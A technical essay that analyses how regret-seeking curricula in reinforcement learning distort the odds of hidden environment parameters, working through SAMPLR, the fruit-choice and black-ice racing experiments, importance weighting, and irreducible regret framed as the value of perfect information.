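The 2022 paper makes a small error in this step by setting P(h | θ*) to 1. On a level with any randomness, even the correct setting produces a particular history only some of the time. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, requires only that the probability be above zero, and the conclusion stays the same.

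If several settings remain possible, the training odds don't cancel, so they affect the value. Suppose, using invented figures for the icy road, that 1 road in 20 has ice at deployment but half the roads in training do. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on ice, and driving slowly earns 6 on either. Driving fast is better if the chance of ice is below 1 in 15. At deployment, driving fast averages 7, so the student should do it, but in training it averages −20, so the student learns to drive slowly.

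Evidence along the way helps only partly. Suppose 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones have frost on the verge. The table gives the chance of ice after each observation.

| What the student has observed | Chance of ice at deployment | Chance of ice in training | Best at deployment | Best in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 50% | fast | slow |
| No frost | 1.2% | 18% | fast | slow |
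| Frost | 30% | 89% | slow | slow |
| Wheels slipping | 100% | 100% | slow | slow |

In the first three rows, the odds of ice, meaning the chance of ice divided by the chance of no ice, are 19 times as high in training as at deployment. Weak evidence multiplies both odds by the same number, so it can't remove the error. The error is harmless in the row with frost, because both chances are above 6.7%. Without frost, the student drives slowly and earns about 6, although fast driving would average about 9.3.

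The direction of the error is hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues expected a curriculum to choose too much ice, but Robust PLR gave the student too little when they tried it on icy race tracks.

Strictly speaking, most mazes also contain aleatoric parameters, because the goal is out of sight for much of the episode. A curriculum that often puts the goal far from the start could teach the student to search the far corners first, which adds some steps. Jiang and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in tasks where the curriculum varies only the goal and the student observes it.

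The derivation also assumes that the student bases its actions on its whole history. A student with limited memory can have false odds about something it once saw. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The agent sees a bit before the first decision but cannot use it for the second. In the target task, the bit is 1 in 10% of episodes. After training on a version where it is 1 in 90% of episodes, the agent gets the second decision wrong and earns 0.55 in the target task, where the best policy earns 0.95.

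### Settings that one distribution leaves out

The argument for settled histories also requires *shared support*, meaning that exactly the same settings can occur in training and at deployment. Jiang and colleagues assume this throughout. They point out that if training leaves out a setting that occurs at deployment, the student can do badly there even when nothing is hidden, because it never practised.

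The opposite case can also cause trouble. Suppose that on real roads, frost on the verge always means ice, but the generator also builds dry roads with frosty verges. The student may then learn from training that frost is an unreliable sign of ice, even though it is a certain one at deployment.

Shared support is a strong assumption for a generator that seeks regret. At a Nash equilibrium, any level with less than the largest regret would lower the generator's average, so the generator gives such levels zero probability. Levels the student has mastered therefore drop out of training, however common they are at deployment. Robust PLR has a similar limitation, because its student learns only from a buffer of stored levels. A neural network may still do well on levels outside the buffer, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

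### Apple or banana

Jiang and colleagues built a task to isolate the problem. At the end of each level, the student finds an apple and a banana and can eat one of them. Only one fruit is correct, and nothing in the level indicates which. The student gets a reward of 3 for correctly choosing the apple, 10 for correctly choosing the banana, and 0 for choosing the wrong fruit.

If the apple is correct with probability q, a student that always eats the apple earns 3q on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 10(1 − q). These averages are equal at q = 10/13, or about 0.77. The main experiment uses q = 0.7, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 3.0. The best policy is therefore to eat the banana every time, even though it is the wrong fruit in 70% of levels.

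Jiang and colleagues do not solve the regret game for this task, so the solution below is a new calculation. It leaves out the rooms the student must cross and assumes the generator knows the exact regret. Let b be the probability that the student eats the banana.

- When the apple is correct, the best policy for the level earns 3 and the student averages 3(1 − b), so its regret is 3b.
- When the banana is correct, the best policy earns 10 and the student averages 10b, so its regret is 10(1 − b).

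The larger of the two regrets is smallest at b = 10/13, where both equal 30/13, or about 2.31.

The generator chooses how often the apple is correct. If that probability is above 10/13, the student does best to eat only apples, and the generator can then raise regret by switching to banana levels. If it is below 10/13, the student does best to eat only bananas, and the generator can raise regret by switching to apple levels. At equilibrium, the generator makes the apple correct with probability 10/13, so both fruits earn the same on average, and the student eats the banana with probability 10/13. Neither side can then gain by changing.

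| Student's policy | Regret if apple is correct | Regret if banana is correct | Expected return at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always apple | 0 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Always banana | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Banana with probability 10/13 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.79 |

The minimax regret policy earns 2.79 under the true odds, 7% less than a policy that always eats the banana. The generator only had to raise the apple's share of levels from 70% to 77% to remove the banana's advantage in training.

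The equilibrium does not depend on the true probability of 0.7. If the apple were correct in only 30% of levels, the game would produce the same student. That student would earn 5.59, whereas always eating the banana would earn 7.

### The fruit-choice experiment

The full task, Stochastic Fruit Choice, is much harder than the choice of fruit at its end. It runs in MiniHack, a library for building small environments from the dungeon game NetHack. The student crosses up to eight rooms and has to kick locked doors open, which takes a random number of kicks. If it kicks a wall by mistake, it loses health and can die. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, and the student earns nothing unless it eats the correct fruit in that time.

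A curriculum should help here. A student that has not learned to open doors almost never reaches the fruit in a level with eight rooms, so it needs practice with fewer rooms first. It is useful to let a generator control the number of rooms, but if it also controls which fruit is correct, it can change the odds.

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of training, each with 10 runs of 200 million steps:

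- Domain randomisation drew the rooms and the correct fruit at random, with the apple correct in 70% of levels.
- Robust PLR selected whole levels for replay, so it influenced both the rooms and the correct fruit.
- A grounded version of Robust PLR selected the rooms but redrew the correct fruit each time with the true odds. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*, and in this task it is equivalent to their more general correction, SAMPLR.

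Students trained with domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0, and those trained with ordinary Robust PLR did worst. Neither group learned to eat the banana consistently. Students trained with the grounded version did, and they also solved test levels with more rooms.

The result supports the claim that fixing the odds helps, but the size of the improvement does not measure how much harm the false odds did. A student that always reached the fruit would average at least 2.1, even if it always ate the apple. Robust PLR's students averaged less than 1.0, so they must have eaten neither fruit in more than half of the test levels. Their main weakness was therefore getting through the rooms. Unstable rewards at the end of the level may have made the earlier steps harder to learn. The network's training can also deteriorate under a replay curriculum, a separate problem that Obando-Ceron,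 Mayor and colleagues (2026) study in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*.

### Why the correct fruit keeps changing

The share of apple levels in Robust PLR's training swung widely during the experiment. Jiang and colleagues explain this by the generator's incentive to maximise regret, which produces a cycle:

1. While the student eats bananas, only apple levels have regret, so the generator supplies those.
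2. On apple levels the banana pays nothing, so the student learns to eat apples.
3. Banana levels now have a regret of 10, so the generator switches to them.
4. The student learns to eat bananas again, and the cycle restarts.

The equilibrium would end the cycle, but the reward does not keep the student there, because every policy earns the same on average when the apple is correct with probability 10/13. Training may also never reach an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a method that provably converges to a local equilibrium, partly by rewarding the generator for spreading its choices over many levels. Convergence could stop the switching, but it would not restore the true odds in the fruit game, because the equilibrium itself has the wrong odds.

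Further runs suggest that switching did more harm than a settled false mixture. Jiang and colleagues also tried q = 0.5 and q = 0.3, and Robust PLR suffered less the further q was from 10/13. The equilibrium calculation predicts the opposite, with a loss of 0.21 at q = 0.7, 0.81 at q = 0.5 and 1.41 at q = 0.3. They argue that when q is close to 10/13, a small change in the mix of levels is enough to reverse which fruit is better. This makes sense for Robust PLR, which can only select from levels that a random generator has drawn with the true odds. At q = 0.3, it has to move the mix much further to make apples the better choice.

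Whether regret drove the switching is less certain. The experiment scored levels by positive value loss, which is above zero only when the student does better than it predicted. A student that always eats the banana and accurately predicts its average return will beat that prediction only on banana levels. Those levels therefore get the high scores, although all the regret is on apple levels. In this simple case, the score would reinforce the student's current choice instead of opposing it.

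The replay settings are another possible explanation. The experiment used a temperature of 0.3 and a staleness weight of 0.3, so the top-ranked level accounted for about 61% of replays. The fruit in that level largely determines the odds in training, so the share of apple levels could swing whenever a new level ranks first. The published comparison does not separate this effect from that of pursuing regret, because both would give the student unstable odds and redrawing the fruit would remove both.

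### Covariate shift and selection bias

The problem's name comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label from input features, also called covariates. Under ordinary covariate shift, the features become more or less common between training and use, but their relation to the label stays the same. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) illustrates a frequent cause, biased sampling, with a survey that asks whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the crowded centre, so hears "yes" too often.

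Jiang and colleagues describe the curriculum's shift as a form of this *sample-selection bias*. However, *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) explains that selection leads to ordinary covariate shift only if it depends on the features alone. In the fruit task, the rooms are features and the correct fruit is the label. Selecting levels with fewer rooms meets this condition, but selecting them by the correct fruit does not, because it changes the odds of the label while everything the student sees stays the same. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) calls this change concept shift, and shows that the total shift caused by selection is the sum of covariate shift and concept shift.

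The difference matters for correcting the training data. The usual remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples whose features are more common in use than in training. If only the fruit's odds have changed, every example gets a weight of 1 and the remedy does nothing. The term "covariate shift" fits better if the covariate is θ itself, since the shift changes how common each θ is but not what happens on a given level. The student has trouble because it can't see all of θ.

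A closer parallel in supervised learning is *latent subgroup shift*, which Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) study in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*. In their example, two hospitals treat the same groups of patients in different proportions. The relation between symptoms and disease differs by group, but the records do not include a patient's group. A model trained at one hospital therefore makes errors at the other that more data from the first hospital cannot remove. If the groups were known, the correction would multiply each group's weight by its share at the new hospital divided by its share at the old one. For a curriculum, the corresponding ratio is P_true(θ)/P_train(θ).

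### Clues that training removes

Matching the odds does not help if the generator also changes what the student can infer from its observations. The derivation above assumes that each setting produces the same histories in training as at deployment. Li and colleagues study what happens when a generator breaks this assumption in one-box Sokoban.

At each step, a hidden variable determines whether delivering the box gives a reward of 10 or −10. It is unfavourable three quarters of the time. In the target task, the box is yellow when the variable is favourable and blue when it is not, so the agent can wait for yellow and then push. If a generator simplifies the task by making the box permanently yellow, the hidden variable still changes with its true odds, but the colour no longer reveals it. Pushing the box then earns ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10, or −5 on average, so the agent learns never to push.

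Li and colleagues tested four curriculum generators, including PLR, on this game and on a maze where the agent has to press a button before it steps onto the goal. Pressing it turns the goal green and guarantees a reward. Until then, the goal blinks red and green at random and gives a reward only 20% of the time. The generators could change the agent's starting position and the colours. In both environments, agents trained with the unmodified generators failed to learn the task.

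The researchers then barred the generators from editing the colours. Their algorithm decides which edits to allow using a diagram of which variables influence which others. It permits an edit only if the edit gives no information about later rewards beyond what the agent's current observations and action already give. This rule allows changes to the starting position but not to the colours. With the colour edits removed, agents from all four generators learned both tasks and did better than agents trained directly on the target task. The algorithm does not need the probabilities in the diagram, but someone has to know which hidden variables affect the reward and which observations reveal them.

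## Correcting the student's updates with the true distribution (2022)

The simplest way to stop a curriculum from teaching false odds is *naive grounding*, which worked in the fruit task. It takes the hidden facts out of the generator's control. The generator still chooses the rest of the level, but each time the student plays it, the training program draws the aleatoric parameters afresh from the ground-truth distribution. If ice is more common on mountain roads, the draw has to depend on the type of road.

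Jiang and colleagues explain that naive grounding is enough when the hidden fact has no effect before the last step of the episode. The correct fruit is one such fact. It changes nothing while the student moves through the rooms, so a curriculum could not use it to give the student better practice.

Ice changes what happens during the drive, so a student has to practise skidding and recovering. Under naive grounding, it gets this practice only as often as ice occurs. If 1 road in 20 is icy, 1,000 episodes contain about 50 icy roads, however badly the student drives on them. The resulting policy may do well on average and still fail on ice.

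### SAMPLR

Jiang and colleagues' more general method, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, lets the generator select icy roads and corrects the student's updates instead. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E over h ∼ D of [ V_true(π | h) ],

where D is the distribution of histories in training. As before, V_true(π | h) is the return to expect after history h if the hidden facts follow their true odds. The curriculum can therefore change which situations the student practises, but not the odds that apply in each situation.

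SAMPLR also needs the probability of each possible state of the level, given the history. If θ′ is the aleatoric part of θ, this *belief* is

B(s | h) = Σθ′ P_true(s | h, θ′) · P_true(θ′ | h).

The last factor comes from Bayes' rule, with the true odds as the starting point. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Robust PLR picks a new or stored level as usual, and the student still learns only from stored ones.
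2. On a replayed level, the program computes the belief from the student's history at each step.
3. It draws a *fictitious state* from the belief. For a car, this state has the real position and speed but a new draw of the ice ahead.
4. The student chooses an action with its ordinary policy, based on what it has really observed.
5. A simulator applies this action to the fictitious state, which produces a fictitious reward r′ and a fictitious next state.
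6. The real level also moves on by one step with the same action, and the program discards the fictitious state.
7. The program updates the policy from the fictitious rewards and next states, scores the level from the same data, and updates the buffer.

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to obtain the fictitious episode needed to score a new level, since it collects only an ordinary episode there.

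### One step on a road with rare ice

The icy road from the previous section illustrates the correction. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on ice, and driving slowly earns 6. Given that the student has seen no frost, the chance of ice is 1.2% at deployment and 18% in training.

Suppose the student has learned to drive slowly, so its value function gives 6. The curriculum has chosen an icy road, and the student happens to try driving fast. The episode ends after this stretch of road.

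| Transition | Probability | Reward | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, on this icy road | certain | −50 | −56 |
| Fictitious, dry | 98.8% | 10 | +4 |
| Fictitious, icy | 1.2% | −50 | −56 |

The fictitious error averages +3.3, so the update makes fast driving more likely. Without the correction, the error would average −6.9 over all the frost-free roads in training, and the student would keep driving slowly.

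On a longer road, the wheels may start to slip. The history then shows that the road is icy, so the belief gives ice a probability of 1 and the fictitious road is icy too. From then on, the student learns to handle ice from full-sized updates, and the curriculum can supply many more of these learning opportunities than naive grounding would.

The paper prints the error for these updates in an unusual form:

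δₜ = r′ₜ + V(s′ₜ) − V(s′ₜ₊₁).

The standard form is r′ₜ + γV(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ). The printed version leaves out the discount factor and swaps the signs of the two values. In the maze corridor where V rises from 0.3 to 0.8 as the goal comes into view, the printed version would give −0.5 instead of about +0.5, so the student would learn to avoid the turn that revealed the goal. The difference is almost certainly a misprint, because the experiments use a standard learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 on the race tracks. Jiang repeats the printed version in the thesis.

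In episodes with many steps, the generalised advantage estimate adds up errors from successive steps. Each later error starts from wherever the real car went, which depends on the real ice. These later errors average zero and only add noise if the value function is accurate, but otherwise the real ice can bias the update again. The race-track experiment used λ = 0.9, which gives later errors considerable weight.

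### Robust ε-Bayes optimality

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it makes the best decision after every history, given the true odds. It is ε-Bayes optimal if its average return under those odds is within ε of the best possible. An ε-Bayes optimal policy can still fail badly on rare levels. With ε = 0.1, for example, it may fall short by 100 on a level that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

Jiang and colleagues define a stricter condition. Let U_θ(π) be the average of V_true(π | h) over the histories that occur on level θ. A policy π is *robustly ε-Bayes optimal* if

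U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(π₁) − ε for every level θ and every other policy π₁.

The shortfall must now stay within ε on every level, however rare, but it is still measured under the true odds. If the history made ice unlikely, a student that drives fast onto unseen ice and crashes has made no mistake by this standard.

The theorem applies to a policy π* that is within ε of the best on D̂, the histories it produces on the levels where its regret is largest. It concludes that π* is robustly ε-Bayes optimal. With π̄ as the best policy under the true odds, the proof takes one line:

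U_θ(π̄) − U_θ(π*) ≤ U_D̂(π̄) − U_D̂(π*) ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because the shortfall on any level is at most the shortfall on the worst levels, which make up D̂. The second is the assumption that π* is within ε of the best on D̂.

The first inequality holds only if regret means the student's shortfall under the true odds. The original definition compares the student with the best policy for each level, which would brake for ice that nobody can see, and regret defined this way may be largest on different levels. SAMPLR computes its scores from fictitious transitions, but the score it uses, the positive value loss, only estimates regret.

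The definition of U_θ is also flawed because it averages over the histories that the policy itself produces, so two policies can be evaluated on different histories of the same level. In the T-maze, suppose the student enters an arm, sees whether the goal is there, and collects the reward one step later. Both arms are worth 0 before the choice, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and ε is 0. But if the goal is on the left, a policy that goes left reaches a history worth 1, and one that goes right reaches a history worth −1. Averaged over the two histories in an episode, these policies score 0.5 and −0.5. The scores are reversed if the goal is on the right, so every policy falls short of the best score by at least 0.5 on at least one of the two levels. The theorem is therefore false as written. The proof works if the definition compares all policies on the same histories, such as those that π*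 produces.

Even with this repair, the theorem assumes that the generator has found the worst levels and that the student has learned to do well on them, which training may never achieve.

### What grounding removes from the score

SAMPLR scores levels using fictitious transitions, so it also changes which levels the generator tends to select. For example, suppose that in the original T-maze both goal positions are equally common, the student always goes left, and its value function correctly gives 0. The table compares regret with the average positive value loss (PVL).

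| Level | Original regret | PVL without grounding | Regret under the true odds | PVL with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on the left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal on the right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without grounding, the level whose hidden fact happened to suit the student gets a higher score. Grounding removes this advantage by redrawing the goal on each visit, so both levels get the same average score.

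But the score is still 0.5 on levels where the student has nothing left to learn. Grounding in effect moves the coin flip from before the episode to after the student's choice, and the positive value loss counts lucky flips in both cases.

Grounding can also make individual scores noisier. This student would otherwise get the same score on every visit to a given level, but with grounding each visit gives 0 or 1 at random, and a lucky draw can put the level at the top of the buffer.

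The simulator could reduce both problems by drawing many fictitious transitions at each step and averaging their errors before discarding the negative part. With 100 draws, the score in the T-maze would fall from 0.5 to about 0.04. SAMPLR makes only one draw per step, and averaging would make it slower.

### Racing on black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in a car-racing game where the student sees the track from above. A random generator builds each training track as a closed curve made of tiles. For each tile it visits, the student earns 1,000 divided by the number of tiles in the track, and it loses 0.1 per time step. Some tiles have black ice, which the student cannot see and which prevents it from accelerating or braking.

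Each track has its own ice rate q, the probability that any one tile is icy. At deployment, q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of 6.25%. Only 3.5% of tracks have a rate above 0.2, and about 1 in 2,100 has a rate above 0.4.

This distribution makes the belief easy to compute. If the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the ice rate follows Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋), so the chance that the next tile is icy is

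(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋).

This chance is 2.8% after 20 dry tiles and 25% after 20 tiles of which 8 were icy. At each step, a second simulator copied the real car's position and motion, redrew the ice on all unvisited tiles from this belief, and applied the student's action.

The experiment compared four methods, each with 10 runs of 5 million steps. The tests used models of Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives the mean return and its standard error.

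| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 15), as at deployment | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true odds, SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well, and both clearly beat ordinary Robust PLR. This is the experiment's best evidence that correcting the odds helps. Robust PLR also did worse than domain randomisation, but only by about 1.2 standard errors of the difference.

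SAMPLR outperformed naive grounding on icier tracks, especially at a rate of 0.4, where its return was more than twice as high. At 0.6 and 0.8, no method trained a good driver. Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement over the other methods was statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001 at 0.4 and 0.6 and below 0.05 at 0.8. The figures in the table support a weaker claim, because SAMPLR's lead over domain randomisation is 2.4 standard errors of the difference at 0.4, 2.6 at 0.6 and 1.5 at 0.8. With ten runs per method, none of these would give a p-value below 0.01. The reported values might be smaller because the test counted each track separately.

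The three methods based on Robust PLR updated their students on only half of the steps, because they used the other half to try out new levels. SAMPLR and naive grounding therefore beat domain randomisation with about half as many updates.

### Less ice instead of more

Students trained with ordinary Robust PLR met too little ice, less per tile than students trained with domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks have higher regret because they give higher returns, and regret grows with returns.

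The score is another possible explanation. The student cannot see ice, so its value function predicts the average return over icy and dry tracks. On a dry track the student does better than predicted, and the positive value loss counts only such gains. Dry tracks would therefore score highly whether or not they have high regret, for the same reason that the goal on the left does in the T-maze.

SAMPLR's students encountered more ice than those of any other method. The noise left in the score may be one reason. If we treat the next tile as a single win-or-lose decision, its average score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of ice. This is about seven times as high when the chance is 25% as when it is 2.8%. Icy tracks would then score highly because their fictitious outcomes vary more. This would have helped here, because the student needed to practise on ice.

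SAMPLR's results on icy tracks may have another cause. The theory assumes that the student can act on its whole history, but the network in this experiment had no memory from one step to the next. It could not keep count of the ice it had crossed, so it had to learn one response to all the histories that look alike. The belief is correct for each of these histories, but the curriculum determines how often each one occurs. Training on more icy tracks therefore also puts more ice in the fictitious draws, which may make the student more cautious. If SAMPLR's students were more cautious, this had little effect on their return under the true odds, which matched that of naive grounding.

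### Requirements

SAMPLR has to set a simulator to a chosen state at every step of an episode. Most reinforcement learning uses simulators that already allow this or that programmers can adapt to allow it. For other cases, Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment, which they leave to future work. Running the second simulator also takes time. A SAMPLR run on the race tracks took 42 hours, compared with 24 for each of the other methods.

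The method also needs the true odds. In a card game these follow from the rules, but for roads someone has to estimate them. If the estimate is wrong, SAMPLR trains the student for the wrong odds. In the invented icy-road example, if 5% of roads are icy but the estimate is 10%, fast driving would appear to earn 4 on average instead of 7, and the student would learn to drive slowly, which earns 6. Jiang and colleagues note that a program can use samples from the true distribution to improve its estimate during training.

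The curriculum would also have to exclude some levels. If the generator built a level that could never occur at deployment, the student might observe a history whose true probability is zero. Bayes' rule would then divide zero by zero, leaving the belief undefined.

In the experiment the belief was exact, because the program read the ice on every visited tile directly from the simulator. The belief may have included information the student lacked, since the student could coast over an icy tile without detecting the ice. Jiang and colleagues used an exact belief to test the correction separately from the errors of a learned model. The experiment therefore did not test how well SAMPLR works when a network has to learn the belief.

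### Off-belief learning

Fictitious transitions come from research on cooperative games, where an agent has to work with partners it has never met. Agents that train together tend to develop private codes that a new partner would not understand. In the card game Hanabi, for instance, players see each other's cards but not their own, and two agents might learn to use a hint about red cards as a signal to discard the oldest card.

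*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) prevents this by training an agent as if all past actions had come from a fixed policy π₀, while future actions come from the policy π₁ that it is learning. If π₀ acts at random, a hint about red cards only reveals which cards are red. The value of a history h is

V(h) = E over s ∼ B₀(h) of [ V₁(s) ],

where B₀ is the belief about the state of the game if everyone has played π₀ so far, and V₁ is the value of continuing with π₁.

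Jiang and colleagues treat the generator as another player, whose only move is to choose θ at the start. SAMPLR trains the student as if θ had been drawn from its true distribution. This also prevents the student from learning correlations that exist only in the curriculum. If the generator often combined sharp bends with ice, an uncorrected student could learn to expect ice at every bend. SAMPLR's fictitious draws contain this link only if it exists at deployment.

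Work on off-belief learning also offers some evidence on learned beliefs. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues trained a network to form beliefs from one policy's games, then had it interpret another policy's games. They used a harder version of Hanabi that allows only two mistakes and does not filter out impossible guesses. The share of steps at which the network guessed a possible hand fell to about 83%, but it stayed above 99.5% when they also trained the network on histories from the second policy.

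A learned belief for SAMPLR could have the same weakness, because a curriculum selects unusual levels. Training the belief network directly on the curriculum's levels would not solve the problem, since the network would learn the curriculum's odds instead of the true ones. Cui and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake by generating the training examples from fictitious states.

### Weighting real transitions instead

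Importance sampling corrects the odds without fictitious states. The student learns from real transitions, each weighted by its true probability divided by its probability in training. Jiang and colleagues mention OFFER, a 2017 method that uses such weights to improve the expected return in a single environment setting.

*FIRE* (2022) applies the idea to computer networks where servers occasionally fail, and trains with more failures than occur in reality. If the true probability of a failure is ε and the training probability is ε₁, each failure gets the weight ε/ε₁ and each step without one gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε₁). On the invented icy road, these weights are 0.1 for ice and 1.9 for a dry road. The weighted average for driving fast is ½ × 0.1 × (−50) + ½ × 1.9 × 10 = 7, which is the true value.

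This method doesn't need a second simulator, but it needs the probability of each level in training. That probability is hard to track for a replay buffer whose contents keep changing.

A fixed weight for the whole level also cancels much of the extra practice. After the wheels slip, the student knows about the ice, but its updates still count only a tenth as much. A program can avoid this by recomputing the weight from the history, as P_true(θ′ | h)/P_train(θ′ | h). Without frost, the weight is 0.064 for ice and 1.21 for a dry road. Once the wheels slip, it becomes 1, as in SAMPLR.

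Weights become unstable when a level contains many hidden facts. Suppose a road has 20 stretches, each icy with a probability of 5% in reality and 50% in training. A road with no ice gets a weight of about 376,000, while one with 10 icy stretches, the average in training, gets about 0.00000006. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (2022) describes the same problem in simulated tests of safety-critical systems, where the less likely sequences have almost no influence on learning, and limiting the weight of each step does not limit the product of those weights. SAMPLR avoids such weights by drawing the hidden facts from the true distribution.

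### Later work

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to extend SAMPLR directly. Jiang argued in 2023 that fictitious transitions would work with nearly any automatic curriculum, but recent research on environment design has mostly addressed other problems. Monette and colleagues, for example, worked on convergence, and their method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments. Jiang also noted that researchers had so far shown the benefits of environment design only in simulation. Testing SAMPLR on a physical system would also show how accurate its estimated odds need to be.

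## Regret that no policy can remove (from 2024)

Correcting the odds in a student's updates does not determine which levels the generator should choose. Even a generator that computes regret exactly can keep choosing levels where the student has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this by adding ordinary mazes to the two identical-looking T-mazes.

In the T-mazes, where the rewards are 1 and −1, the minimax regret policy is to guess, which leaves a regret of 1 on each level. An ordinary maze gives a reward of 0.9 at the goal and nothing otherwise, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. At equilibrium, a generator that maximises regret therefore draws each T-maze half the time and never draws an ordinary maze.

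The student can tell the two kinds of maze apart, so it could learn to solve the ordinary mazes without doing worse in the T-mazes. But minimax regret depends only on the largest regret. A student that guesses in the T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so both count as equally good.

Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*. The game does not favour any minimax regret policy over another, and once the student reaches one, it stops improving on levels that the generator no longer draws.

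Training can also stagnate partway through. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.45 and −0.45, guessing would leave a regret of 0.45. The generator would then favor an ordinary maze only while the student failed it more than half the time.

When Beukman and colleagues gave Robust PLR the exact regret as its score, it trained the student almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. They designed this test to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is because a single policy can often do well on all levels and because current methods only estimate regret. Estimating regret would help little in this example. If we treat each maze as a single decision, positive value loss, which is one such estimate, averages 0.5 on a T-maze when the student guesses, but at most 0.225 on an ordinary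 maze.

### Splitting expected regret in two

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, contains an identity that separates the regret a student can remove from the regret it can't. Let U(π, Λ) be the average return of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ. The average regret is then

G(π, Λ) = E over θ ∼ Λ of [ U(π_θ, θ) ] − U(π, Λ).

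The first term is the average return of someone who knows every level in advance. It does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret:

min over π′ of G(π′, Λ) = E over θ ∼ Λ of [ U(π_θ, θ) ] − max over π′ of U(π′, Λ).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

G(π, Λ) = [ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ) − U(π, Λ) ] + min over π′ of G(π′, Λ).

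The part in brackets is the student's shortfall from the best single policy, which training can remove. The last term is the *irreducible regret* of the distribution.

For example, suppose the goal is on the left in 80% of T-mazes. Always going left earns 0.6 on average, and knowing the goal's position would earn 1, so the irreducible regret is 0.4. A student that guesses earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. Always going left would reduce that by 0.6, leaving the irreducible 0.4. If the student could identify each level from the start, a single policy could follow π_θ on every level θ, and the irreducible regret would be zero.

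*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) had already stated the same identity for an agent that does not know which environment it is in.

A generator that scored only the shortfall would not avoid the problem, because irreducible regret is a property of a distribution of levels. On a single T-maze it is zero, because "always go left" or "always go right" is a perfect policy there, so all of the student's regret on that level counts as shortfall. If the student usually goes left, the generator can keep choosing the maze with the goal on the right, then switch once the student adapts. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a game played for the shortfall has no equilibrium if two environments have no optimal policy in common.

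### What it would be worth to know the level

Decision analysts have long used the same quantity as irreducible regret under another name. The *expected value of perfect information* is the amount that a decision-maker would gain on average by learning all the unknown facts before choosing. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer and gives this formula, written here for an action a with utility u:

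EVPI = E over θ of [ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E over θ of [ u(a, θ) ].

If the action is a whole policy and the utility is its return, this is exactly the irreducible regret. On the invented icy road, where 1 road in 20 has ice, a driver who knew which roads had ice would drive slowly on those and fast on the rest, and would average 9.8. Without this knowledge, the best policy is to drive fast everywhere, which averages 7. Knowing about the ice is worth 2.8 per road, so a student that can't see it has an average regret of at least 2.8.

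*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health researchers, notes that information has value only if it changes the decision. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly proves that no regret remains if one action is best in practically every state that the history allows. So a hidden fact can make a level harder, or change its reward, without adding irreducible regret. The regret appears when the best action depends on the hidden fact.

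### The distribution that a regret maximiser settles on

The link to the value of information also shows which tasks a perfect regret maximiser ends up generating. The argument below is a new derivation from the published results, not a theorem from any of these papers.

Let I(Λ) be the irreducible regret of Λ, and let (π₀, Λ₀) be an equilibrium of the regret game. For any other distribution Λ,

I(Λ) ≤ G(π₀, Λ) ≤ G(π₀, Λ₀) = I(Λ₀).

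The first step holds because no policy, including π₀, can have less average regret than the minimum. The second holds because the generator cannot gain by moving away from Λ₀, and the last holds because the student cannot gain by moving away from π₀. The equilibrium generator therefore picks the distribution under which knowing the hidden facts is worth the most. The student's shortfall there is zero, so all the regret the generator finds is irreducible.

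The *minimax theorem* guarantees that such an equilibrium exists if the game is finite. It says that the order of the two choices does not matter:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ) = max over Λ of min over π of G(π, Λ).

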